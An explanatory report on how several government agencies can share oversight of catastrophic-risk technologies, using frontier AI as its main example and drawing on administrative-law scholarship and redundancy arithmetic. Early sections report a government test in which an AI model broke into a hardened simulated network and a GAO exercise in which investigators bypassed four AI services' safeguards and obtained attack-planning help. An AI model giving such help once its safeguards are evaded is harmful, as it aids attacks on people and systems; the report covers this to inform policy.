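# Coordinating several government agencies to oversee technologies with catastrophic risks

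## Three ways to assign oversight of a dangerous technology

Governments usually divide oversight of dangerous technologies by subject, with one agency for medicines, another for aircraft and another for nuclear reactors. Some technologies do not fit this division. One response is interagency coordination, in which several agencies keep their own legal powers over a hazard and align how they use them. One alternative is self-regulation, in which developers or a profession set and enforce their own rules, with or without government encouragement. Another is single-agency control, in which one body holds the main powers to approve, inspect and stop a technology.

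Artificial intelligence is a current example. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach what the company calls the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model, given suitable tools and access, can without human direction find previously unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, tested Astra and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network with strong controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke in on every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model never did, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026). The models were tested without their cyber safeguards, and the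 result does not prove that they could evade a competent security team.

A model at this level might also be able to help a user redesign a virus. OpenAI's rulebook, the Preparedness Framework, covers biological and chemical capabilities as well as cyber ones because one general-purpose model may acquire all three. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security helps civilian agencies and companies defend their networks, the Department of Defense protects military networks, and the FBI investigates break-ins. The Departments of Agriculture and of Health and Human Services control who may hold the most dangerous pathogens, and a unit in the Commerce Department tests AI models. Each of these bodies has a claim on part of the problem, but none has a mandate to oversee the whole model. The pathogen rules, for instance, apply to laboratories and the people in them, not to a model that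 gives advice. This can create a jurisdictional gap, a hazard that no agency has the legal power to control or considers it its duty to control.

In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, the legal scholars Freeman and Rossi (2012) used the term "shared regulatory space" for any problem over which several agencies hold overlapping or related powers. Such problems are common, since the average law delegates power to almost three executive agencies, according to a 2016 count cited in *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*. Shared spaces in which one mistake could have enormous consequences are less common.

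### What is different about a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a chance, often small, of harm so large that repair, insurance and compensation cannot remedy it, such as an engineered epidemic or the long failure of a national power grid. Most regulators never have to consider such risks. Road safety officials, for example, can count crashes, change a rule and count again, and over decades they learn from their errors what works.

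When disasters are rare, the count is nearly always zero, which gives very little information about how good a regulator is. Suppose a regulator's rules leave a 1% chance of disaster each year, independently of other years. The chance of thirty years without a disaster is 0.99 to the thirtieth power, or about 74%. A regulator that cut the yearly chance to 0.1% would have a 97% chance of the same record, which is only about 1.3 times as high. Officials therefore have to rely on substitutes such as near misses, audits and simulations like the British one, and people can dispute all of them.

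The other difficulty is that an agency that waits for the first accident before tightening its rules may not get a second chance, because the damage may be final. Overlapping authority that looks wasteful in ordinary regulation can therefore be worth having. Camacho and Glicksman (2021) note in *Designing Regulation Across Organizations* that a second agency with power over the same danger works as a safety net, and that policymakers may want one most where the effects are costly or irreversible.

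### What each model promises

Self-regulation could be fast and well informed, because developers learn what a model can do before anyone else. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, well before its models came near the higher thresholds, to set out what it would do when they did. Critics object that a company with revenue at stake is judging its own conduct, and that its safeguards may fail. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of the US Congress, bypassed the safeguards of four widely used AI services and got usable help with planning an attack from each in under twelve hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety,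 security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that two senators, Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, urged the administration in October 2026 to make federal safety standards and independent testing compulsory.

Putting a single agency in charge is meant to give applicants one place to apply, one set of standards to meet and the public one body to hold responsible. Critics usually object that the agency may come to serve the firms it regulates (known as capture), that the whole government will miss whatever the agency misses, and that merging agencies may only turn disputes between them into disputes within the new one.

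Interagency coordination is meant to produce joint decisions while leaving specialists in their own agencies. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, adds that agencies that consult can test one another's information and ideas. Opponents point to delay, mutual vetoes and how easily each agency can assume that a hazard is another's responsibility. Shah (2019) raises a constitutional objection in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, arguing that laws requiring agencies to coordinate may blur their accountability to the president.

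### The tools of coordination

Coordination can mean anything from a telephone call to a veto, and much of the disagreement about whether it works arises because people have different tools in mind. These tools differ in who has power over which agencies and what they can make those agencies do.

Information sharing is the lightest form of coordination. Officials call one another, share drafts and meet over lunch, but nobody can require them to. Agencies can also formalize the exchange. In 2005, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the commission that regulates futures markets agreed on a procedure for FERC to request trading data. But the agency that receives information doesn't have to act on it. Health officials could receive a worrying test result about an AI model and file it away without doing anything.

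Consultation requires an agency to ask for another agency's view but lets it make the final decision. Freeman and Rossi grade American consultation laws by how hard they make it to ignore the advice. Under the federal pesticide law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "may consult" others before it registers a product, which it could probably have done anyway. Before it issues regulations under the same law, the EPA must consult the Departments of Agriculture and of Health and Human Services, and if they reply within thirty days, it must publish their comments with its response. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has even less discretion when it licenses a hydropower dam. It may reject another agency's recommendation only if it believes that following it would conflict with the law, and it must publish findings to support the refusal. The Endangered Species Act requires agencies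 to consult the wildlife services before major actions. The acting agency formally keeps its discretion, but it risks penalties and defeat in court if it disregards the advice, so the advice can work as a veto.

A memorandum of understanding is a written agreement in which agencies divide up tasks, set procedures or commit staff. In 2010 the Departments of Defense and of Homeland Security used one to cooperate on cybersecurity, with senior people from both working in a joint unit under the National Security Agency. Courts generally will not enforce these memoranda, even though they read like contracts. Agencies sometimes neglect them for years, and a signatory that is unhappy with one can stop it by not cooperating. ACUS recommended including measures of progress and expiry dates so that the signatories would have to review the agreement. A signed memorandum can therefore bind an agency less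 than a well-drafted duty to consult, so any ranking of the tools by strength is rough.

Naming a lead agency puts one agency in charge of the process while the others keep their powers. The lead can set a timetable and maintain the record, but its ability to enforce the timetable depends on its leverage over the other agencies, as the siting of power lines on US federal land showed. In 2005 Congress, tired of long delays, told the Department of Energy to coordinate the permits. The next year, the department and eight other agencies signed a memorandum confirming it as lead. But it had too little leverage over the others, and applicants still went from agency to agency in sequence. After months of negotiation under the Obama administration, nine agencies signed a new agreement in 2009 that set deadlines and created a single shared record. It also moved the lead on federal land to the Departments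 of the Interior and of Agriculture, which manage most of that land.

With a joint rule, agencies write one regulation together, and courts can enforce it against them more readily than a memorandum. The best-known American example set standards for new cars in 2010. EPA regulated greenhouse gases in grams per mile and the highway safety agency regulated fuel economy in miles per gallon, under statutes that differed even on whether a manufacturer could pay a fine instead of complying. Staff from the two agencies met often, sometimes daily, formed joint technical teams and produced a single compliance programme. Once issued, the rule bound both the agencies and the car makers. But no agency has to start a joint rule unless Congress orders one or a president presses for it, as Obama did in this case. Joint rules are uncommon, making up 139 of 3,572 federal rules in 2010, or 3.9%. Freeman and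 Rossi think the method suits agencies that can see a common gain, and they want an arbiter where conflict is high.

Concurrence requires an agency to obtain another's consent before it acts. FERC, for example, cannot authorise a liquefied gas terminal that would affect military training unless the Secretary of Defense agrees. This gives the second agency a veto, so for a catastrophic hazard it matters a great deal which act needs consent. When a developer needs the consent of three agencies to release a model, any one of them can stop a dangerous release, but requiring all three to agree before the government orders a withdrawal lets any one of them keep the model on the market.

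A coordinating body is at the top of the range. This is a council, task force or office that brings the agencies together. Without binding power, it can only convene, persuade and report. After the 2008 financial crash, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, made up mostly of the heads of the financial regulators. Freeman and Rossi describe it as an arbiter because it provides a forum for disputes over jurisdiction. Camacho and Glicksman are less impressed, because Congress gave it no authority to dictate how the existing regulators should supervise banks. The council is a fairly weak arbiter if its members can reject its answer.

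Other coordinating bodies have more power. The Director of National Intelligence has some control over the intelligence agencies' budgets and personnel, and statutory power to direct them. The White House office that reviews major regulations can hold up an executive agency's draft rule while other departments comment on it. When Freeman and Rossi wrote in 2012, its review did not extend to independent commissions such as FERC, which Congress has partly shielded from the president. President Trump extended it to them by executive order in February 2025. A later president could withdraw that order, so a White House coordinator's reach may change with the administration.

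### Central, overlapping, coordinated

Camacho and Glicksman argue that assigning oversight involves three choices, and that legislators who confuse them adopt solutions to the wrong problem. Debates tend to treat the three as a single choice, which Biber (2012), another legal scholar, describes as whether to lump decisions together or split them apart.

- **Central or dispersed:** how many bodies hold the authority. One commission for all AI hazards would be central, and the present spread of cyber, health and defence agencies is dispersed.
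- **Overlapping or distinct:** whether two bodies hold the same power over the same thing. If Commerce and Homeland Security could each halt a model on cyber grounds, their authority would overlap. If one handled cyber risks and the other biological ones, it would be distinct.
- **Coordinated or independent:** whether the bodies must deal with one another before they act.

Each of the three is a matter of degree, and a position on one does not determine the others. Their closest example to a catastrophic technology is large-scale climate engineering, which a single actor might deploy with irreversible effects worldwide. They suggest combining central control of its research and deployment with overlapping authority as a safety net and international coordination.

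Before 2008, a bank could choose a lenient regulator by choosing its charter. *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2020) attributes this to distinct authority, whereas many experts blamed too much overlap. A bank could escape a strict regulator because that regulator had no power over it once it had chosen another. More overlap would have prevented this, but regulators would have duplicated some of each other's work.

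Their other main example is less convincing. They hold that the inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 found a failure of coordination among intelligence agencies, and that Congress responded by centralising control under a new Director of National Intelligence. But Freeman and Rossi list the same office as a tool of coordination. Both pairs of scholars agree about the director's powers but classify the office differently, which suggests that a coordinating body with enough control over money and staff starts to become a form of central control.

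The answers can also differ by task. Agencies overlap only when they share both a subject and a function, such as setting standards, inspecting or enforcing. For food safety, Camacho and Glicksman would centralise data collection, where scale and common formats help, but have several agencies analyse the data, which they may interpret differently. By the same reasoning, one laboratory could test AI models for the whole government while cyber, health and defence officials each drew their own conclusions from the results.

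### What could count as evidence

No one can run a controlled experiment on these arrangements. Comparing existing ones is also difficult, because governments often reorganise after a failure, which puts new structures in fields that already have problems. Catastrophes also almost never occur. Camacho and Glicksman report a general shortage of empirical work on how governments design public institutions, and the available evidence is indirect. Legal argument and formal models can show what a structure should do if their assumptions hold. Statistical studies measure more common harms in fields where several agencies share the work. Case histories, accident inquiries and audits show how particular arrangements worked or failed, though inquiries mostly follow failures and so provide little evidence about successful coordination. The record of AI oversight is the most relevant to a model like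 Astra, but it covers only a few years.

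## The legal and institutional arguments for shared authority

### Why legislatures divide authority

The US Congress often gives two or more agencies a share of the same job. Freeman and Rossi collect several explanations for this and do not claim that any one of them fits every case. Some concern self-interest. Each congressional committee oversees particular agencies, and its members try to win new powers for those agencies because this helps them deliver benefits to their voters. When the House debated a climate bill in 2009, for example, the chair of its Agriculture Committee insisted that the Department of Agriculture, not the EPA, should certify which farm emissions could count as offsets. Sharing also lets members take credit for popular decisions and blame agencies they don't oversee when something goes wrong.

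Dividing authority can also make a compromise possible. Freeman and Rossi show this with a model adapted from the political economy scholars McCubbins, Noll and Weingast. Suppose the president, the House and the Senate are bargaining over car emissions. Each has its own ideal mix of environmental strictness and protection for established manufacturers, and each will reject a law that it expects to leave it worse off than no law. If either the EPA or the transport regulator held the power alone, it would choose a policy that at least one of the three finds unacceptable. Creating a new agency would be expensive. But if both existing agencies hold the power, they have to settle somewhere between their own preferences, and all three would prefer some of those compromises to no law. The model explains why lawmakers would agree to divide the power, but it doesn't guarantee that the agencies will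 settle on one of those compromises, and a policy that the president and both chambers accept may still be unsafe.

Lawmakers may also have more public-spirited reasons for sharing authority. They may want the knowledge of several specialised agencies, or hope that an industry will find two regulators harder to win over than one. Some sharing is accidental. Congresses add new duties to old ones over decades, and courts then read the statutes in ways their drafters may not have expected, so the result may be an arrangement that nobody would vote for as a whole. In 2007, for example, the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act let the EPA regulate greenhouse gases, which created a potential overlap with the highway safety agency's power over fuel economy.

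A division of authority is hard to undo whatever its origin, because committees, agencies and the groups they serve all defend what they have. But its origin affects how likely later coordination is to succeed. Freeman and Rossi expect Congress to resist coordination that threatens benefits its members deliberately arranged, and to accept coordination or even help with it when the division was accidental. By that reasoning, agencies whose division of authority predates a new technology should be among the easier ones to coordinate, since no committee designed the division with that technology in mind.

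### Four kinds of divided authority

Freeman and Rossi distinguish four kinds of divided delegation. Many scholars call all four redundant, but Freeman and Rossi think the word is misleading because it suggests that two agencies are doing identical work.

Agencies have overlapping functions when Congress gives them essentially the same task. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce the laws against monopoly, although one agency could presumably do this alone. Their roles still differ, because the Justice Department can seek criminal penalties while the FTC mostly seeks orders about future conduct.

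Related assignments give agencies the same kind of task in different areas. Fifteen federal agencies have some part in food safety. The Food and Drug Administration sets standards for most foods and the Department of Agriculture for meat, poultry and processed eggs, while the EPA limits pesticide residues. In 2008 GAO found inconsistent oversight, poor coordination and inefficient use of resources. Freeman and Rossi argue that the greater danger arises when no agency is responsible for the system as a whole, as in American financial regulation before the 2008 crash.

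Agencies have interacting assignments when their missions differ but they interfere with one another's work. For example, park, forest and land agencies manage much of the land along the western US border, though border security is not their main job. Immigration and customs officers have to work on that land, and the wildlife service has to protect endangered species there that the officers' patrols might disturb.

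The last kind requires concurrence, which several agencies had to give before a power line could cross federal land.

Different tools suit different kinds of shared authority. Freeman and Rossi recommend joint rules mainly for overlapping or closely related functions, where firms need one consistent standard. They favour compulsory consultation where agencies' missions conflict and knowledge is scattered among them. Memoranda can help with all four kinds, but they are better for agencies' internal business than for policies that impose burdens on the public.

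Some divisions of authority should stay as they are. Congress assigned one body to write and enforce workplace safety standards and a separate commission to hear employers' challenges to them. Close coordination between the two would damage the impartiality that Congress was trying to protect.

### Combining and splitting

Freeman and Rossi doubt that merging agencies works as a general solution. They accept that some mergers make sense, and they cite a 2011 GAO review that listed thirty-four areas of possible duplication.

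Part of their objection is political. After the 2008 crash, Congress considered merging the securities and futures regulators but kept them separate. It also left the division of food safety oversight among agencies largely unchanged when it rewrote the food law in 2011. Presidents may want mergers more than legislators do, but they cannot carry out a large reorganisation without Congress.

A more important objection to merging agencies is that it may just move coordination problems inside the new agency. The Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001, absorbed functions from more than forty agencies. Disputes over who should investigate drug trafficking continued, and the Government Accountability Office warned in 2009 that the arrangements could duplicate investigations and put officers at risk. The new Director of National Intelligence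 also still had to coordinate with the Defense Department's intelligence units.

These examples are good evidence that merging agencies is not enough, but merging may still help. A department head can settle a dispute between two bureaus that might have to go to the White House if they were in separate departments. Homeland Security is also an unusual case, because Congress assembled it in an emergency from very many parts, and Freeman and Rossi say only that its benefits are debatable.

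In *The More the Merrier*, Biber replies that no government can permanently settle the choice between one agency and several. Oil drilling, for instance, harms wildlife. A single agency responsible for both drilling and wildlife protection can weigh one against the other, but its work on one may interfere with its work on the other, and it may lose the benefits of specialisation. Two agencies can each do one job well, but they will obstruct each other whenever drilling affects wildlife. As long as a government has several goals that affect one another, it has to accept one set of these problems.

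Biber also identifies limits to the earlier argument. The leading example of successful coordination, the joint standards for new cars, involved two agencies with a common goal. In other cases one agency lobbies another to change its plans or can veto them, and the same structure may fail when agencies are opposed in this way. He adds that scholars have mostly studied pressure from Congress, courts and the White House, and have looked too little at what happens inside agencies. Whether an office of engineers will cooperate with an office of lawyers may depend on professional habits that are not covered in any statute. Sometimes the best outcome is for one agency to let the other take over.

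### What division gains and what it costs

Freeman and Rossi judge coordination by its efficiency, effectiveness and accountability. Efficiency covers the costs to agencies and the firms they regulate, effectiveness is whether decisions are well informed and hard for private interests to manipulate, and accountability is whether Congress and the public can see what agencies are doing and correct it. They argue that where several agencies already share a problem, the costs of coordination should be weighed against those of contradictory rules, duplicated work and outright failure, and not just against the costs of one agency acting alone. They judge coordination favourably, but they rely on reasoning and selected examples, and they ask the government to start tracking what coordination costs.

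Expertise is probably the best argument for keeping agencies separate. When the EPA and the highway safety agency wrote their joint car standards, the highway agency revised several parts of its cost-benefit model in light of EPA research. The two agencies adopted common inputs but kept separate models, so each could still check the other's results, whereas a merged agency might have kept only one model. Consultation can also introduce facts that officials in an agency with a closed culture would rather not hear.

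Agencies fight for larger budgets and resist losing authority, and their officials may treat a duty to consult other agencies as a formality. Advice can also come too late. Before the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the agency that approved offshore drilling had apparently already made its decisions when government ocean scientists raised environmental concerns. Freeman and Rossi suggest setting up joint technical teams at the start and making the deciding agency help pay for them. This should help advice arrive on time and ease staff shortages, but it may not help when one agency sees the other as a rival.

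Resistance to capture is a more conditional benefit. Lobbying two regulators costs an industry more than lobbying one, and a tougher agency may make up for a weaker one. But Biber points out that this benefit depends on which agencies can act alone. A group that wants to stop an activity has to capture both agencies if either can allow it independently, but only one if that agency can veto it. Similarly, a company fighting an order to withdraw a product needs only one friendly agency if every agency must consent to the order.

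Firms can also use one regulator against another. During the financial crisis, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, tried to deal with failing banks and change mortgage terms on a large scale. Large banks appealed to the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, and their appeals appear to have weakened these efforts. Freeman and Rossi answer that formally aligned agencies are harder to isolate. That's plausible for agencies willing to align, but Freeman and Rossi concede that the risk is highest where agencies refuse to coordinate at all.

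Rivalry between agencies can expose errors. If the offshore drilling regulator enforced its safety rules badly, a Coast Guard inspection of the same rig might still find the fault. When agencies monitor one another, Congress also has less monitoring to do. Critics reply that shared authority lets each agency neglect a duty and blame the other. Freeman and Rossi think coordination reduces this danger, because staff who work closely together can see when the other agency is shirking.

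They also admit that close colleagues may become less willing to challenge each other, though they expect staff to keep protecting their own agencies' missions. This problem is harder for rare disasters than they acknowledge. Agencies that use the same data can make the same mistake, which engineers call a common-cause failure, and there may be no series of small accidents to reveal it. In formal models, the benefit of redundancy depends heavily on how independent the checks are.

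A government can start quickly by using powers that already exist. Existing agencies have inspectors, legal authority and experience defending their decisions in court, and a president can bring them together without waiting for a new law. The Reagan administration did this in 1986, when it assigned biotechnology products to existing regulators. But progress may slow later, because laws written for older hazards may not cover the new one, and coordination cannot give agencies powers that none of them has.

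Agencies with equal standing may also wait for someone to lead. The law that followed the 2008 crash required financial regulators to do a great deal of work jointly, but GAO found in 2011 that seven of the nine regulators it examined had no written policies for coordinating their rules.

Good leadership can change this, at least for a narrow task. In 2008 American agencies were using very different figures for the harm done by a ton of carbon dioxide. The transport department proposed $7, the energy department used a range from zero to $20, and the EPA had preliminary estimates of $40 and $68. The figures differed partly because agencies disagreed about whether to count harm outside the United States. In 2009 and 2010, two White House offices led a group that agreed on a common set of four estimates, with a central value of $21 and an upper one meant to allow for a possible catastrophe.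 The group had to settle only one input to cost calculations, not what any agency should regulate. Such leadership can also end when a president leaves office. Jimmy Carter set up a council in 1978 to keep agencies' rules from conflicting, and it disbanded after Ronald Reagan took office.

### When many could act and none must

*Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003), by the legal scholar William Buzbee, is the best-known account of the problem of blurred responsibility. The title refers to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders who share a pasture each add animals until the grass is gone. In Buzbee's version, people share the opportunity to regulate and use it too little.

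Suppose three agencies could each require safety tests for a new technology, but no law tells any of them to do so. An agency that acts has to find the staff, face the industry's anger and defend its rule in court. If the rule works, everyone benefits, including the two agencies that did nothing, but if it fails, the agency that issued it gets the blame. Each agency therefore has reason to wait for another to go first, and all three may keep waiting. Voters who want action do not know which agency to press, so the agencies feel little pressure to act. Biber summarises the result as free-riding and under-regulation.

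Agencies can fight over turf and still leave gaps in oversight if they compete for work that brings money and credit and avoid other work. Preventing a rare disaster often brings neither, because nobody can see the disaster that didn't happen.

Courts offer limited help because plaintiffs can challenge an agency's failure to act only when the law requires a specific action, as the Supreme Court held in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). A statute that says an agency "may" regulate doesn't usually meet that test. So the natural remedy for Buzbee's problem is to give one named agency a definite duty and a deadline. That agency could then no longer assume that another was in charge, and the others could keep their powers as a safeguard.

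The legal scholar Jacob Gersen examined how agencies' powers fit together in *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006). The powers Congress gives agencies can overlap, but they can also "underlap", leaving part of the field uncovered. Gersen is more favourable to overlap than Buzbee, because competition between agencies can produce better information and give Congress more influence over them.

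His article followed *Gonzales v. Oregon*, a Supreme Court decision of the same year that shows how uncertain the boundaries of authority can be. The attorney general had declared that doctors broke federal drug law when they prescribed controlled drugs to help terminally ill patients die, even though Oregon permitted it. The Court rejected his reading because Congress had divided authority under that law and had not given him the power to decide what counts as proper medical practice.

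Agencies' authority can overlap in one part of a field and leave gaps in another. Before the 2008 crash, the securities and futures regulators both claimed authority over one type of financial contract, while some nonbank financial institutions escaped regulation.

Buzbee and Gersen describe two ways a jurisdictional gap can arise. In Buzbee's case, an agency has the power to act but lacks a reason to use it, so a clear duty may be enough. In Gersen's, jurisdictions underlap, meaning that no agency has the power and only new legislation can supply it. A task force's most useful early work may be helping to find out which kind of gap it faces.

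### Two remedies for emerging technologies

New technologies make both problems worse because they cut across old legal categories and develop faster than legislatures can act. Two proposals that predate current AI systems show how differently people have responded.

In *Coordinating Technology Governance* (2015), Gary Marchant, a law professor, and Wendell Wallach, an ethicist, proposed governance coordinating committees. Each committee would follow one emerging field, such as synthetic biology or AI and robotics, but would not regulate it. It would collect information, track what agencies, companies and professional bodies were doing, look for gaps and duplication, and bring people together to recommend solutions, which could include voluntary codes and technical standards as well as law. They compared this role to an orchestra conductor's. They recognised that a committee without legal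 power would need credibility, money and a leader whom the different sides trusted, and that none of these would be easy to secure.

J. Clarence Davies, who had helped plan the creation of the EPA in 1970, proposed a much larger change in *Oversight of Next Generation Nanotechnology* (2009). He argued that the existing system could not handle materials engineered at the scale of billionths of a metre. The same material might turn up in a cosmetic, a factory and a river, and different laws and agencies would cover each. His proposed Department of Environmental and Consumer Protection would combine six bodies: the EPA, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the Geological Survey, and the federal agencies that regulate workplace safety, research workplace hazards, and study the oceans and atmosphere. The new department would have put more weight on science and monitoring than the existing regulators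 did.

Davies had the better answer to Buzbee, since one department with one head could not easily wait for someone else to act. But four of the six bodies he wanted to combine belonged to four different departments, and all six had defenders in Congress. His plan therefore faced the political resistance that Freeman and Rossi describe, and Congress never adopted it. The new department would also have been limited to environmental and consumer harm. A technology with cyber and military uses would have fallen partly outside its remit, so the government would still have needed to coordinate it with other departments or reorganise again.

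A coordinating committee is cheap and quick to create, and its membership can change with the technology. However, it may identify a gap in oversight that no agency can or will fill. The proposals are partly compatible, because a committee could start work at once and collect the evidence Congress would need before creating a duty, a new power or a new department. But a committee that can only make recommendations offers little protection against a danger that may do irreversible harm before Congress acts.

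### Courts and the president since 2024

Two changes in American law affect how much agencies gain by agreeing with each other and who can make them agree. The first concerns courts. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute that it administered. The doctrine fitted shared authority badly because two agencies might read the same statute differently, and some courts refused to defer for that reason. Freeman and Rossi proposed in 2012 that judges should instead favour an interpretation the agencies had adopted together, which would have rewarded them for coordinating.

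The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about fishing companies that objected to paying for government-approved monitors on their boats. It held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. Courts therefore do not automatically defer to agencies' reading of an unclear law, however many agencies agree on it.

The practical loss is smaller than it may appear. Even under *Chevron*, agreement between agencies counted for little by itself. In 2009 the Supreme Court reviewed a water pollution rule that the EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers had issued jointly, and it seems to have applied the same tests it would have used for a rule from a single agency. Judges may still find a well-reasoned and consistent interpretation persuasive, and agencies that have tested each other's arguments may produce a better one.

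*Loper Bright* also left in place the separate test for policy choices, under which courts ask whether an agency considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons. Freeman and Rossi expected good coordination to help most under this test, because it adds data and forces agencies to deal with objections early. Congress can still expressly give agencies discretion. If a law told two agencies to define together which AI capabilities require a licence, their definition would have a much firmer legal basis than a joint reading of a statute written before models with those capabilities existed.

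The second change is in the president's control over independent commissions. Congress has traditionally protected the members of some commissions, including the FTC, from dismissal without a good reason. In 2012 Freeman and Rossi saw the president as the natural coordinator of the agencies, but they thought he had less control over these commissions. President Trump's order of February 2025 required the commissions to send their major rules to the White House for review and to consult it on their priorities and strategic plans. The order also gave the White House budget office a say in their spending and made legal interpretations by the president and the attorney general binding on everyone in the executive branch.

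This makes agencies less likely to disagree, but it also makes their agreement less informative. Freeman and Rossi had warned that a consensus may show only that the president is strong or the agency heads are weak. If officials must all adopt the same reading of a law, a court learns little from their agreement.

In March 2025 Trump also removed the FTC's two remaining Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he did not claim any of these. Members of at least eight independent agencies sued over their dismissals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*.

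On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners and served as the legal basis for other independent agencies. The majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them, and that the Constitution puts this power under the president. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), the ruling allows a president to dismiss the heads of most independent regulators at will.

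The Court left open whether the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is different. In a separate case on the same day, *Trump v. Cook*, it voted five to four to keep in place an order that stopped Trump from removing Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, while her lawsuit continued, according to Ballotpedia. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes that ruling as narrow and based on the administration's failure to let Cook argue her case. Financial regulation may therefore keep one important agency that a president cannot easily direct.

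*Slaughter* affects coordination mainly by letting a president threaten to dismiss commissioners who refuse to join a memorandum, share data or work on a joint rule. This partly answers the complaint about weak leadership. But the ruling doesn't move any legal power from one agency to another. If Congress has given a licensing decision to a commission, the president can replace the commissioners, with the Senate's consent to their successors, but cannot give the decision to a department. The president also cannot use dismissals to fill a gap in the statutes or cancel a duty to consult.

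The ruling also weakens part of the case for sharing authority. Congress may divide power to keep some decisions away from presidential politics, and Freeman and Rossi cited the FTC's independence as one reason its work on monopolies did not simply duplicate the Justice Department's. Two agencies whose heads fear dismissal by the same president are less likely to contradict each other, and a serious mistake in the White House can spread to both. The change matters most for nuclear reactors and much of the electricity grid, where commissions hold the main powers. It matters less for frontier AI, because presidents could already dismiss the heads of the departments responsible for cybersecurity, defence, health and commerce.

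## What models of redundancy predict

In government, redundancy means having more than one agency able to detect the same danger, so that if one misses it, another may still catch it. Agencies that answer to the same president may make the same mistake, and simple arithmetic from the study of redundancy can show how much protection this removes.

### Landau's case for duplication

*Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), by the political scientist Martin Landau, opens with an emergency landing. His plane's rudder had malfunctioned, and the pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau wrote that an airliner is reliable because it is a very redundant system. Administrative reformers, by contrast, wanted every unit to have its own job and none to duplicate another's.

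Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post on military purchasing, shows the weakness of that ideal. If a job has 100 steps with no backups, and each step works 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds only 36.6% of the time (0.99^100). Landau took his answer from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown that a system of unreliable parts can be made as reliable as desired with enough spares. The cost need not be enormous, because each added backup multiplies the protection.

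Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes an example about car brakes from Jonathan Bendor, who later turned Landau's idea into formal models. If a brake circuit fails one time in ten, two independent circuits both fail one time in a hundred, and three all fail one time in a thousand.

The same calculation applies to regulators. Suppose three agencies review every new product, and each misses a dangerous one with probability 0.1. If they err independently and any of them can stop the product, a dangerous one gets through with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. On average, the three agencies would let through one of every 1,000 dangerous products, compared with 100 for a single agency.

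Overlap can also expose errors that an organisation working alone wouldn't notice. Acquisition Talk gives the example of the US Defense Department, which was paying over $400 million on average for a rocket launch and had no good way of knowing this was too much until SpaceX offered launches for under $100 million. In a later paper, *The Arrogance of Optimism*, Landau and Chisholm called efficiency the most pernicious doctrine in public administration.

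### Two kinds of mistake

Landau's calculation covers only dangerous products, but regulators also have to deal with safe ones. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann 1993) builds Landau's work into a fuller theory of how organisations become reliable and applies it to NASA, which lost the shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Before a launch, NASA could mistakenly approve a flight that would end in disaster or ground a shuttle that would have flown safely. A structure that prevents one of these mistakes tends to cause the other.

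Suppose each of the three agencies also wrongly objects to a safe product with probability 0.1. If any agency can block a product, a safe one passes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the agencies refuse 27.1% of safe products. If all three must object to block a product, they refuse a safe one with probability only 0.001, but a dangerous one gets through whenever at least one agency misses it, which happens with probability 0.271. Under majority rule, either error requires at least two agencies to be wrong, which happens with probability 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.001 = 0.028.

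| Rule for refusing a product | Dangerous product approved | Safe product refused |
|---|---|---|
| One agency decides alone | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Any one of three can block | 0.001 | 0.271 |
| Two of three must object | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| All three must object | 0.271 | 0.001 |

Which rule is best depends on how common dangerous products are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 products are dangerous. On average, one agency would approve 10 of these and refuse 990 safe products. Three agencies with a veto each would approve 0.1 dangerous products and refuse about 2,683 safe ones. They would stop 9.9 more dangerous products than one agency but refuse 1,693 more safe ones, or about 171 for each additional dangerous product stopped. The extra refusals are well worth accepting if a dangerous product could start an epidemic, but probably not if the worst it could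 do is cause a rash.

The agencies could also reduce the trade-off by objecting less readily. If each wrongly objected to only 3.5% of safe products, the three together would refuse about 10% of them, which is no more than one agency does in the example. Each would presumably miss more dangerous products. But even if each missed 20%, the probability that all three would miss a given dangerous product would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. Several agencies with vetoes can therefore approve fewer dangerous products and refuse fewer safe ones than a single agency, as long as their errors are independent.

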